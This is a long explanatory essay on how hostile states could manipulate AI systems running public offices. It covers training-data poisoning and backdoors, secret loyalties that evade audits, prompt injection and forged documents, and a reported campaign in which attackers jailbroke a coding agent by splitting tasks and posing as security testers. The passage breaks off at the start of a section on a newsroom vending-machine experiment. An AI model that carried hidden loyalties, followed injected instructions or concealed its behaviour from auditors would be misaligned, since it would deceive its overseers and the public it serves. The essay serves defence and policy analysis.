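# Protecting AI-run public institutions from manipulation by hostile foreign powers

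## What is an AI-run public institution, and why would a foreign state attack it?

An AI-run public institution is a public body in which an AI system makes binding decisions, or makes them in effect because the people who could overrule it rarely do. A licensing office, a tax authority or a procurement agency could become one. No government is publicly known to have one yet, but several have taken steps toward it, including Albania, which has given a chatbot the title of minister.

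States have long tried to steer each other's officials with bribes, blackmail, flattery and planted advisers, and counter-intelligence services are experienced at catching them. But most of that experience assumes the official is human. When the official is software, some of the old methods of manipulation stop working, while others that would never have fooled a clerk start to work. Researchers have no AI-run institution to study, so they rely on evidence from AI agents under test, automated scoring systems, elections and public code. Only some of this evidence transfers well to AI-run institutions, and some hardly transfers at all.

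The *screening office*, an invented example, is an AI-run office that approves or refuses foreign purchases of critical infrastructure, such as ports and power stations. Governments already screen such purchases with human staff. A company that wants to buy a container port sends the screening office its ownership records, sources of finance and plans for the site. An AI system reads the file, looks the company up in registers and news archives, and issues a decision with legal force. A hostile state that could steer the office's decisions could get a valid permit to buy the port through a front company.

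### How much does the AI decide?

An institution can hand over more or less of its work. It helps to separate four degrees of delegation:

1. The AI advises. It summarises the port file and suggests an answer, and an official decides.
2. The AI decides subject to approval. It drafts the decision, which takes effect when an official signs.
3. The AI decides alone. People look at a case only if somebody appeals or an auditor picks it out.
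4. The AI writes the rules. It sets the criteria for later cases, for instance how large a foreign shareholding counts as control.

An office can become AI-run without any change in the law and without anyone choosing it, even if officials still sign every decision. Whether humans actually run the office depends on what the officials do before they sign. An official who gets forty AI-written drafts a day has about twelve minutes for each, and will spend less if the drafts are usually right.

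A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that this has happened, because officials would also rarely overrule a good system. A better test would be to slip deliberately wrong drafts in among the real ones and count how many the officials stop.

The degrees differ in how many reviewers an attacker has to deceive. If the AI only advises, a false document has to fool both the AI and an official who may know the company's reputation. If the AI decides alone, the document only has to fool the AI. If the AI writes the rules, the attacker may not need to interfere in the port case at all. Slightly loosening the definition of "control" would allow the purchase and every similar one, and an auditor who checked the individual decisions would find that each one followed the rules.

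### What there is to attack

These AI systems are mostly built around a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called *weights*, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The developer sets the weights by *training* the model. This means running huge quantities of text through it, adjusting the weights a little each time it predicts wrongly, and then adjusting them again in later rounds to favour the kinds of answer the developer prefers. The weights then stay fixed until someone retrains the model. Engineers can copy the weights exactly but can't read them like ordinary code, so they learn what a model will do mainly by trying it.

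The institution that deploys the model adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions in ordinary language that come before every case. The screening office might use it to tell the model to apply the investment act, refuse any buyer under sanctions, and ask for more papers when the ownership chain is incomplete. If the office also connects the model to tools, it becomes an *agent*, which works in a loop. The model picks a step, such as searching a company register, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step until the task is finished. A screening office would need an agent because the buyer's paperwork alone isn't enough to judge a port sale.

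An attacker could target any of these parts. They could tamper with the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, steal the weights and practise attacks on them in private, or break into the office's computers and edit the system prompt. The easiest approach may be simply to lie on the application.

Security engineers traditionally have three aims. *Confidentiality* means that outsiders can't read what they have no right to read, such as a bidder's trade secrets or the AI's weights. *Integrity* means that the system and its data are free from secret or unauthorised changes. *Availability* means that the system works when people need it. Integrity probably matters most for an institution that makes decisions, but protecting it doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the AI with false documents. Suppose the front company forges its ownership records and the AI approves the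 sale. The hostile state gets its port, yet the system kept its integrity in the engineer's sense, because nobody tampered with the weights, the prompt or the file the applicant submitted.

### Diella, the AI "minister"

Albania has the closest thing to an AI-run public institution, though it is not a close match. In January 2025, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians obtain certificates and other public services. AKSHI developed the chatbot and still runs it, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. AKSHI uses OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's cloud and writes the workflows and scripts around them. The early version helped people find the right service, while the portal's older software still produced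 the documents.

In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed the chatbot to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a brief in public procurement. At the presentation to parliament, opposition members banged their fists and shouted over Rama until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Their party also had a fair question, which El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) records: if this minister makes a mistake or assists a fraud, whom do the police arrest, the programmer?

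Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". He also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only the work of processing data and returning answers quickly. By his description, Diella advises, which is the lowest degree of delegation and falls short of an AI-run institution. The post came with no building, staff or budget, El País (Uruguay) reports, and the government never designated anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the lack of a legally responsible person to the Constitutional Court.

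Reporters who looked for the minister's actual work found little. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot and reported that Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, said there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In September, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear almost a year after the appointment. Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that the team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early for a proper assessment, and that any assessment should look at Diella's intended job, which is to check whether bidders are eligible and spot irregularities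 among them. That is a reasonable standard, though it means there is almost nothing to assess yet.

Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported for the public broadcaster that the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026. According to the video message in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the service had by then handled over 3 million interactions, had helped to issue over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal, and was running at about 20,000 interactions a day in its version 4.0. These figures come from the project itself and describe a busy help desk. In the message, the transformation of procurement is still a future task, fourteen months after the appointment.

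In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials in a corruption case. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging the agency's tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when IntelliNews relayed the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, and none of the accused had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing, and nobody has shown that anyone manipulated the AI.

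The case is still relevant because the alleged corruption was at AKSHI, the agency that writes the scripts governing what Diella does. If the prosecutors are right, a criminal group bought the help of the agency's leaders, and a group with that help would not need to fool any software. A foreign intelligence service could try the same thing with more money and better cover. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, expressed a version of this worry to El País, saying that AI may become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse if the system that deploys it lacks integrity.

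### Larger plans and better numbers

The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious official target. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (April 2026) announced a plan to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI agents within two years. A progress review in May, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Taken literally, these statements describe AI that decides alone, at least for part of the state. But the plan is still a target, and progress towards it will be hard to measure. An agent that renews parking permits would count the same as one that approves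 port sales.

In April 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, published an inventory of the AI uses that 56 agencies had reported. The number of uses rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

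ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133 uses for 2024, which makes the rise about 69% rather than the apparent doubling. NASA accounts for roughly a quarter of that rise. It reported 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260%, according to FedScoop. The Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

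For anyone worried about foreign attack, the inventory's omissions matter more than its growth rate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the certification it describes. Other agencies may certify common commercial products in bulk instead of listing each use, but they must report "high-impact" uses individually. FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies disclose their high-impact uses. A count of uses also doesn't show how often officials overrule the software, which determines whether an office is AI-run. The United States government plainly uses a lot of AI, but these numbers don't show how much of it effectively makes decisions.

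### What a hostile state would want

The most obvious thing a foreign state could gain is a favourable decision, such as the one about the port in the invented example. A patient state might prefer a small, lasting bias in how the office treats a whole class of buyers. Such a bias is worth more than a single permit and is harder to detect, because no single case looks scandalous.

Sometimes a hostile state would be satisfied just to stop the screening office from working. It could flood the office with thousands of plausible applications, or knock its computers offline during a crisis. The damage would depend on what the law prescribes when the office misses a deadline. Investment stops if applications lapse, but if they are approved by default, the attacker can get its permit by disabling the office.

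The last aim is public distrust, and there is a real example. In early December 2025 a Croatian satirical outlet joked that police had arrested Albania's AI minister over a bribe of 14 bitcoins. *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) traces what followed. Pravda, a network of around 90 websites that automatically translates and republishes pro-Kremlin material, ran the joke as fact at least five times in several languages. Days later Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house, repeated it in a meeting with Vladimir Putin as proof of the dangers of AI. On 16 December, Albanian prosecutors announced the real investigation into AKSHI. Pravda recycled a New York Times article about it in the same way, which made the bribery story more believable.

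The network attacked Diella without touching the software. A security team could protect the weights, the prompt and the servers perfectly and still fail to stop a story like this from damaging people's willingness to accept the institution's decisions. It is not known how many Albanians believed the story, and Karaj notes that many already regarded the minister with scepticism and irony.

### What it can bring to the job

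Ordinary fraudsters also attack public offices, but a state can spend more and wait longer. It can set up a front company years ahead, have it make a few harmless purchases, and study how the screening office reacts to each one. Its professional spies can recruit an administrator or place one. It can also pressure a supplier within its borders and use hackers, whose work AI is now making cheaper.

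*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known account of this. Anthropic said that it had detected a group that September using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Human operators chose the targets and built a framework around the agent. The agent scouted the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

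Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. To get Claude to cooperate, the group split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. The attackers first deceived an AI about who they were, much as a front company would try to deceive the screening office. The account is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical traces others would need to check it.

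Models have become much more capable since then. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that their hacking skills are improving quickly. So a foreign intelligence service may soon need fewer specialists for an operation that once took a team of them.

A test environment is usually easier to hack than a defended government network, and developers train the models they release to refuse many requests for help with hacking. Those refusals protect against ordinary customers but would do much less against a state that had stolen a model's weights or trained a comparable model of its own. Planning a government office on the assumption that skilled hacking labour will stay scarce would be a mistake.

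### Deceiving an AI and bribing an official

Rama's case for Diella is that technology "has no friends", doesn't accept coffees and doesn't fear reprisals. He has a point about bribery. A model can't be bought with money or a job for a relative, or blackmailed over an affair, which rules out many of the traditional methods of foreign influence.

Bribery has drawbacks for the briber, too, and an attack on software removes some of them. Bribes leave financial traces. In the AKSHI case, the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, accounts and cash, and investigators found that one of the accused businessmen owned a villa in France worth about €2.6 million. A bribe also creates an accomplice, who may confess, brag or turn out to have been working for the other side. An attacker who deceives a model pays it nothing that investigators could trace, and the model has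 no record of the plot that could expose the attacker.

The larger difference is scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred officials in a human screening office split the files evenly, and that each official a foreign state approaches has a 10% chance of reporting it. To influence 20% of the files, the state must approach twenty officials. If they act independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 12% (0.9^20), so bribery on that scale is likely to be exposed. If one model handles all the files, a trick that works on one application may work on any application with the same features, and the attacker needs to find it only once. A second AI that checks the first one's decisions may not help much if both run on the same model, since the same trick could fool both.

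Many flaws, however, only help with certain kinds of case, and a trick placed in an application is useless where the attacker can't submit one. Once engineers discover a trick, they can also repair every copy of the system and, if the office kept its records, rerun old cases to see which decisions change, which isn't possible with a bribed official. An AI-run office is therefore harder to corrupt by old methods such as bribery, but easier to corrupt across many decisions at once by exploiting a flaw in its software. It is also easier to clean up afterwards, if someone notices the corruption.

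A foreign service can still bribe the engineers, administrators and contractors who maintain the model. A single administrator who can change the system prompt unobserved is worth more to that service than any one of the hundred officials was.

### Has it happened?

Nobody has publicly documented a foreign state manipulating the decisions of a government AI in office. The Pravda episode was propaganda about an AI, and the Albanian inquiry concerns people and tenders. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, attackers used AI as a hacking tool against organisations that included government agencies.

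How reassuring this is depends on why the record is empty. There has been very little to attack so far: Diella doesn't yet award contracts, and the Emirati programme is only months old. That is probably enough to explain the empty record, but the explanation will weaken as governments delegate more. Attacks could also be missing from the record because the systems most worth attacking are in defence and intelligence, where governments wouldn't announce a breach. A successful manipulation could also go unnoticed because it would look like an ordinary decision.

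The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that no AI agents were secure against malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, and that any AI working among adversaries, with untrusted data or input, is vulnerable. He was writing about AI agents in general, but his warning applies to almost any AI-run public office, because it has to accept applications from strangers, some of whom may work for a foreign state.

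## Can a foreign state corrupt the model before it takes office?

A hostile state could influence the screening office before it opens by interfering with the model's training. That training takes months and usually happens at a company outside the government's control, on more text than anyone could read.

A foreign state could try to corrupt the model during training or delivery. It could plant text on the public web, the source of most of the text used in *pretraining*, the long first round of training. It could also tamper with the smaller, mostly private sets of chosen examples used in later rounds, called *fine-tuning*. The developer then either runs the model as a service on its own computers or gives the government a file of weights to run itself, and a state could replace that file. It could also recruit one of the developer's employees or put pressure on the company.

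### What corruption could look like

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged screening model would miss things or work slowly, and ordinary performance tests should detect that. They think sabotage is unlikely while AI matters little to weapons programmes.

The mildest form of subversion is a general political bias. If a model favours one state's view of the world, the bias will appear in many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. Testers have measured such bias in models on the market, though that doesn't show that anyone planted it to influence a foreign government.

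A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger. A backdoored screening model could judge every file properly except those containing a certain phrase, and the front company would put that phrase in its application. Researchers have built many backdoors in laboratories, and Banerjee and Aarne describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The case suggests that an outsider can influence a commercial model through public data, although loosening a chatbot's refusals is very different from steering an official decision.

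A *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests across many situations without a trigger, would be worse. The model would work out which buyers, such as the front company, served the hostile state, approve them whenever it could do so plausibly, and conceal the pattern from auditors. Nobody has demonstrated a loyalty this broad, though researchers have built a much narrower version. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and planning skill it would require, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) likewise treats secret loyalties as a danger from AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025. Those judgements need rechecking with each generation of models.

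### The 250-document experiment

*Data poisoning* means planting material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That was reassuring, because developers train larger models on more text, and even 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could supply.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For each size they used about twenty *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to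 create a backdoor, which was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Its 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish using *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next words a reader would have to choose among. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

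The number of poisoned examples also largely decided whether attacks on fine-tuning data worked, even when researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor in an agent's use of its tools. Near the threshold number of poisoned examples, chance decided whether a run succeeded, and the error measure that engineers watch during training gave no warning.

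So a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. But Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it through the developer's collection and cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied that step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) and concluded that attackers could feasibly get poison in through public discussion pages. Attackers using this approach, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", still can't control which documents a developer selects.

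### Does a planted backdoor survive the rest of training?

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. If fine-tuning regularly erased backdoors, poisoned web pages would be a much smaller problem for a government.

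Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned each model in three rounds on clean data to produce an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. Their backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was something a user might naturally include in a request, the largest model ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the attacker had to plant an unusual string in the material the agent was reading, the largest model ran the command on 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the models almost never misbehaved. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a government that checked only performance before buying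 would have missed the backdoor.

These percentages somewhat overstate the attacker's chances. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts, while a screening office might decide each file only once. (An attacker with several front companies would get several tries.) The attack also used a large amount of poisoned text, since 0.1% of the training text came to about half a million documents by the paper's ratios. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that used the weaker kind of trigger. Making an agent act on command may therefore take far more than 250 documents, and nobody has run the experiment on a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate rose with model size across the range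 they tested.

All these backdoors produce simple, fixed responses, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that poisoning could plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances. But approving a file is also a simple, fixed response, so to get its port, a hostile state might need only a model that approves any file containing the trigger. The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger stays in the office's records, where suspicious investigators could find it by removing parts of the file one by one until the decision changed.

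### Why a loyalty is harder to plant

The 250-document result doesn't show how much poisoned data it would take to make a model loyal to a foreign state. Writing gibberish after a trigger is a simple learned response, but a loyal model would have to recognise who stands to gain in cases its trainers never wrote down, and hide its loyalty when asked.

In the best comparison so far, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. With everyone else they behaved like normal assistants. This *narrow* loyalty still depends on a condition, so it falls between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty.

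The model showed the trained loyalty to a politician in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, and in at most one of a hundred involving a different politician. Lamerton and Roger trained this loyalty into the 7-billion-weight model with 60,237 conversations, some of which taught it when *not* to show the loyalty. They used the same technique to train in an ordinary backdoor, which triggers a fixed response, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Even this limited loyalty therefore took roughly 67 times as much training material as the fixed response.

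They also controlled the fine-tuning, whereas someone planting text on the web would not. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoned web text could produce a sophisticated loyalty at all, since that may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. An intelligence service could write sixty thousand conversations cheaply. Getting them into a company's private training data would be harder and would probably take an insider.

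### Insiders and swapped weights

Most fine-tuning data is private, so a foreign service would need to break in or have an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the web and underestimate the risk from their own staff. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could also infiltrate.

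Senior people are a particular problem because they can override the controls that bind everyone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects a greater source of secret loyalties than foreign adversaries. But a foreign service can recruit or blackmail an executive, so for a government worried about a foreign state, the two threats may be the same.

An attacker could also prepare a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the approved one before or after delivery. This is the easiest of the attacks to detect. Engineers can compare a digital fingerprint of the approved weights with one computed from the running file, and a cryptographic signature shows who approved them. The check is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Neither the fingerprint nor the signature can reveal whether the model was poisoned before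 it was approved.

### What official tests of Chinese models found

The supplier itself may answer to a hostile state. Buyers can't observe what happened inside the company, but they can test its models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4.

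The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. Language made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that CAISI tested in November 2025. On average, it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures shouldn't be used to rank Kimi against DeepSeek, but they suggest that an office should test a model in every language in which it reads files.

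CAISI also measured *agent hijacking*, in which an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working on. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to do this as agents built on the leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The difference may be shrinking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese model released in June 2026 against 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other models with downloadable weights, but not as long as the closed American ones. So the earlier weakness probably depended on how much work the developers had put into security.

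The GLM-5.2 assessment did not test for political bias, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluation of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 covered only hacking skills. The bias figures above therefore describe models from 2025, and both companies have since released successors.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its DeepSeek tests. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be sound, and because the weights are public, a government with no stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese AI can repeat them.

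The tests can't reveal intent. A model can pick up the party line from censored text or from a developer obeying domestic rules, even if nobody planned to influence a foreign office. A backdoored model could pass every test, because the testers would have no reason to use the trigger. It is also uncertain whether a model that repeats a state's propaganda about history would be lenient with a port buyer from that state. The screening office could check this more directly by submitting the same application many times, changing only the buyer's country, and comparing the decisions.

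### Whose model should a government use?

The worst way to use a rival state's model is as a hosted service, because the supplier would see every file and could change the model at any time, even for a single case. Downloading the weights and running them on government computers, as CAISI did for its GLM-5.2 tests, removes both problems. The government can then freeze the model and examine its internal workings. But it still knows little about how the model was trained, and the supplier's state can practise attacks on its own copy of the weights.

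Refusing Chinese models is also harder for some countries than for others. The United States gives up little by refusing them, because the best American models are ahead. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the gap for a model tested in April 2026. But an eight-month lag hardly matters for reading company registers, so a cheap, downloadable Chinese model will look good enough to many governments. Most of them have no leading developer at home. Albania, for example, relies on American models for Diella.

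If the government uses a domestic commercial model, it can inspect, sue or prosecute the supplier. This helps protect against pressure on the company and against swapped weights. It helps much less against poisoned public data, because American and Chinese developers both collect text from the open web. A company that keeps its weights secret may also be reluctant to show them to auditors, so the government should negotiate access to the weights and training records before it signs the contract.

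A government could train its own model, which would let it control the data and vet the staff, but this would be very expensive and would probably produce a weaker model. If it instead fine-tuned somebody else's downloadable model, as a smaller state almost certainly would, it would inherit any corruption already in that model. Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. Forethought adds that a single central project concentrates power in its leaders, and recommends avoiding one unless other risks make it necessary.

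Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work, and Forethought recommends several independent providers for critical systems. This should help against a corrupt insider at one company, who can't tamper with another company's model. It helps less if the models were trained on the same poisoned pages.

For an office that screens ports, a domestic or allied supplier that opens its weights and records to inspection looks like the best option at present. Country of origin is only a rough guide to how much a government can verify, so if no supplier will agree to inspection, a model with public weights on the government's own machines may be better than a closed one from a friendlier country, at least if the government has people able to examine it.

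### How well do the defences work?

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record where and when they collected each training document, which model wrote any artificial text, and every change they made afterwards. These records let engineers trace a backdoor to its source after someone discovers it, and work out which other models were trained on the same material. They don't stop an attack, since a poisoned web page still has a genuine address.

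Filters are meant to remove poisoned data before training, but some gets through even when the defenders know what kind of attack to expect. Lamerton and Roger tested a case favourable to the defenders, in which the poisoned conversations openly encouraged political violence. They had an AI monitor rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set looked. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

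A sample of 100 would contain, on average, about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the top rating picked out half of them or fewer. That is good enough for a small fine-tuning set, because a single correct alarm should lead to a full search. But at the concentration in Souly and colleagues' largest model, a random sample of 100 pretraining documents would almost certainly contain no poison. The developer would have to screen everything, and even a low rate of false alarms would mean discarding a great deal of good text.

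To guard against insiders, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that two or more people approve every change to the data or the model, that logs resist tampering, and that no single team understand the whole filtering system. Developers can also plant known bad samples to check whether the filters catch them. These precautions slow the work down, and splitting up knowledge makes the few people who understand everything the most attractive recruits for a spy. It is hard to say how well the precautions would work against a state, because this kind of security is still underdeveloped. To find out, Banerjee and Aarne want the government to arrange authorized tests in which intelligence agencies attack developers' systems and private firms try to poison leading models.

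The remaining defence is to audit the finished model for hidden aims, but Lamerton and Roger's results are discouraging. Their auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They asked the models directly about their loyalties, started answers for them to complete, and let them write both sides of a conversation. The auditors detected no secret loyalty in any model when they knew only that models can have one, or even when they knew what activated the loyalty but not whom it served.

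Detection improved when the auditor knew the beneficiary. The best method was then to ask direct questions, which exposed the loyalty of the 7-billion-weight model in 5 of 30 conversations (17%). Untouched models never revealed such a loyalty under the same methods, so an auditor who knew whom to ask about, and kept asking, would have caught this model. No method exceeded 3.3% on models whose poisoned examples Lamerton and Roger had diluted with ordinary ones. A state would presumably also train its model to deny the loyalty more consistently.

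Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds long conversations. The loyalty showed up only when Petri was given both the beneficiary and the condition, and then in 40 to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. An audit with that information can also falsely accuse a clean model. The smallest untouched model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor always needs a clean model for comparison.

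A screening office has an advantage over most buyers because it already knows which few states it is worried about. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary with each plausible condition. With ten beneficiaries, fifty conditions and twenty conversations per pair (invented numbers), that makes 10,000 conversations, which a government could afford. But the number grows quickly as the list of conditions gets longer, and the search fails if the right condition isn't on it.

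Auditors who can examine the weights seem to do better. Lamerton and Roger cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which methods that look inside a model could recover a hidden objective that direct questioning never revealed under realistic conditions. They also cite work showing that a simple statistical detector can spot some backdoors from a model's internal activity. Nobody has yet reported such tests on the narrow loyalties, and it isn't known whether the detectors would work against a model trained to evade them. Even so, these methods are the main reason for a government to insist on access to the weights.

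Since poison can get past all of this, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. That suits their own backdoor, because a command to download and run a stranger's program looks suspicious whatever prompted it. But a corrupt approval of a port sale looks like any other approval, so to catch it a reviewer would have to investigate the buyer again without relying on the model's account of the file.

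## Can it be deceived through the documents and messages it handles?

An attacker can fool even a model that nobody corrupted in training, because the screening office has to read whatever applicants send. The front company that wants the port writes most of its own file and can put anything in it.

A language model takes in its instructions and its evidence as one sequence of tokens. When the office's agent opens the port case, the sequence begins with the system prompt, followed by the buyer's letter and ownership records. The software then adds every register entry or news article that the agent looks up. Markers in the text show where each part starts, and developers train their models to follow the system prompt and treat web pages only as information. But the model has learned this only from examples, and no separate mechanism prevents a sentence on page 40 of the buyer's business plan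 from steering it as the system prompt does.

Older software can separate commands from data more reliably than a language model can. A program that looks up a company in a database can send the command and the company's name separately. The database then treats the name as a name, even if somebody has registered a company whose name looks like a command. Engineers can't yet do the same inside a language model, because the same weights process everything it reads.

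In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material that an AI reads, and the AI mistakes it for an instruction. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report released with a new model), Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells an agent to send out recent internal messages. The port buyer could hide a line in its business plan telling the AI to treat the ownership as confirmed. Anthropic also points out that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

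A forged ownership certificate can deceive a model without hidden instructions, by falsely stating that a pension fund in an allied country owns the buyer. A model that separates instructions from evidence perfectly could still approve the sale, because relying on certificates is part of its job.

An attacker can also claim authority it doesn't have, for instance by sending an email that appears to come from the ministry and exempts the buyer from screening. The office does take orders from the ministry, so the model's only mistake in treating the email as an order would be believing that the ministry sent it.

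Human clerks fall for forgeries and impostors too, so public offices have long had remedies for both, such as checking signatures. An AI-run office needs these as well as a model trained to ignore hidden instructions. That training won't help the model spot a good forgery, and checking signatures won't catch a hidden instruction in a business plan that the buyer really wrote and signed.

### The vending machine at the Wall Street Journal

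A newsroom experiment in late 2025 shows how forged authority can deceive an AI agent. Joanna Stern, who looked after the vending machine, describes it in the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). For three weeks, Claudius, a customised version of Claude, ran a shop installed by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI-run businesses.

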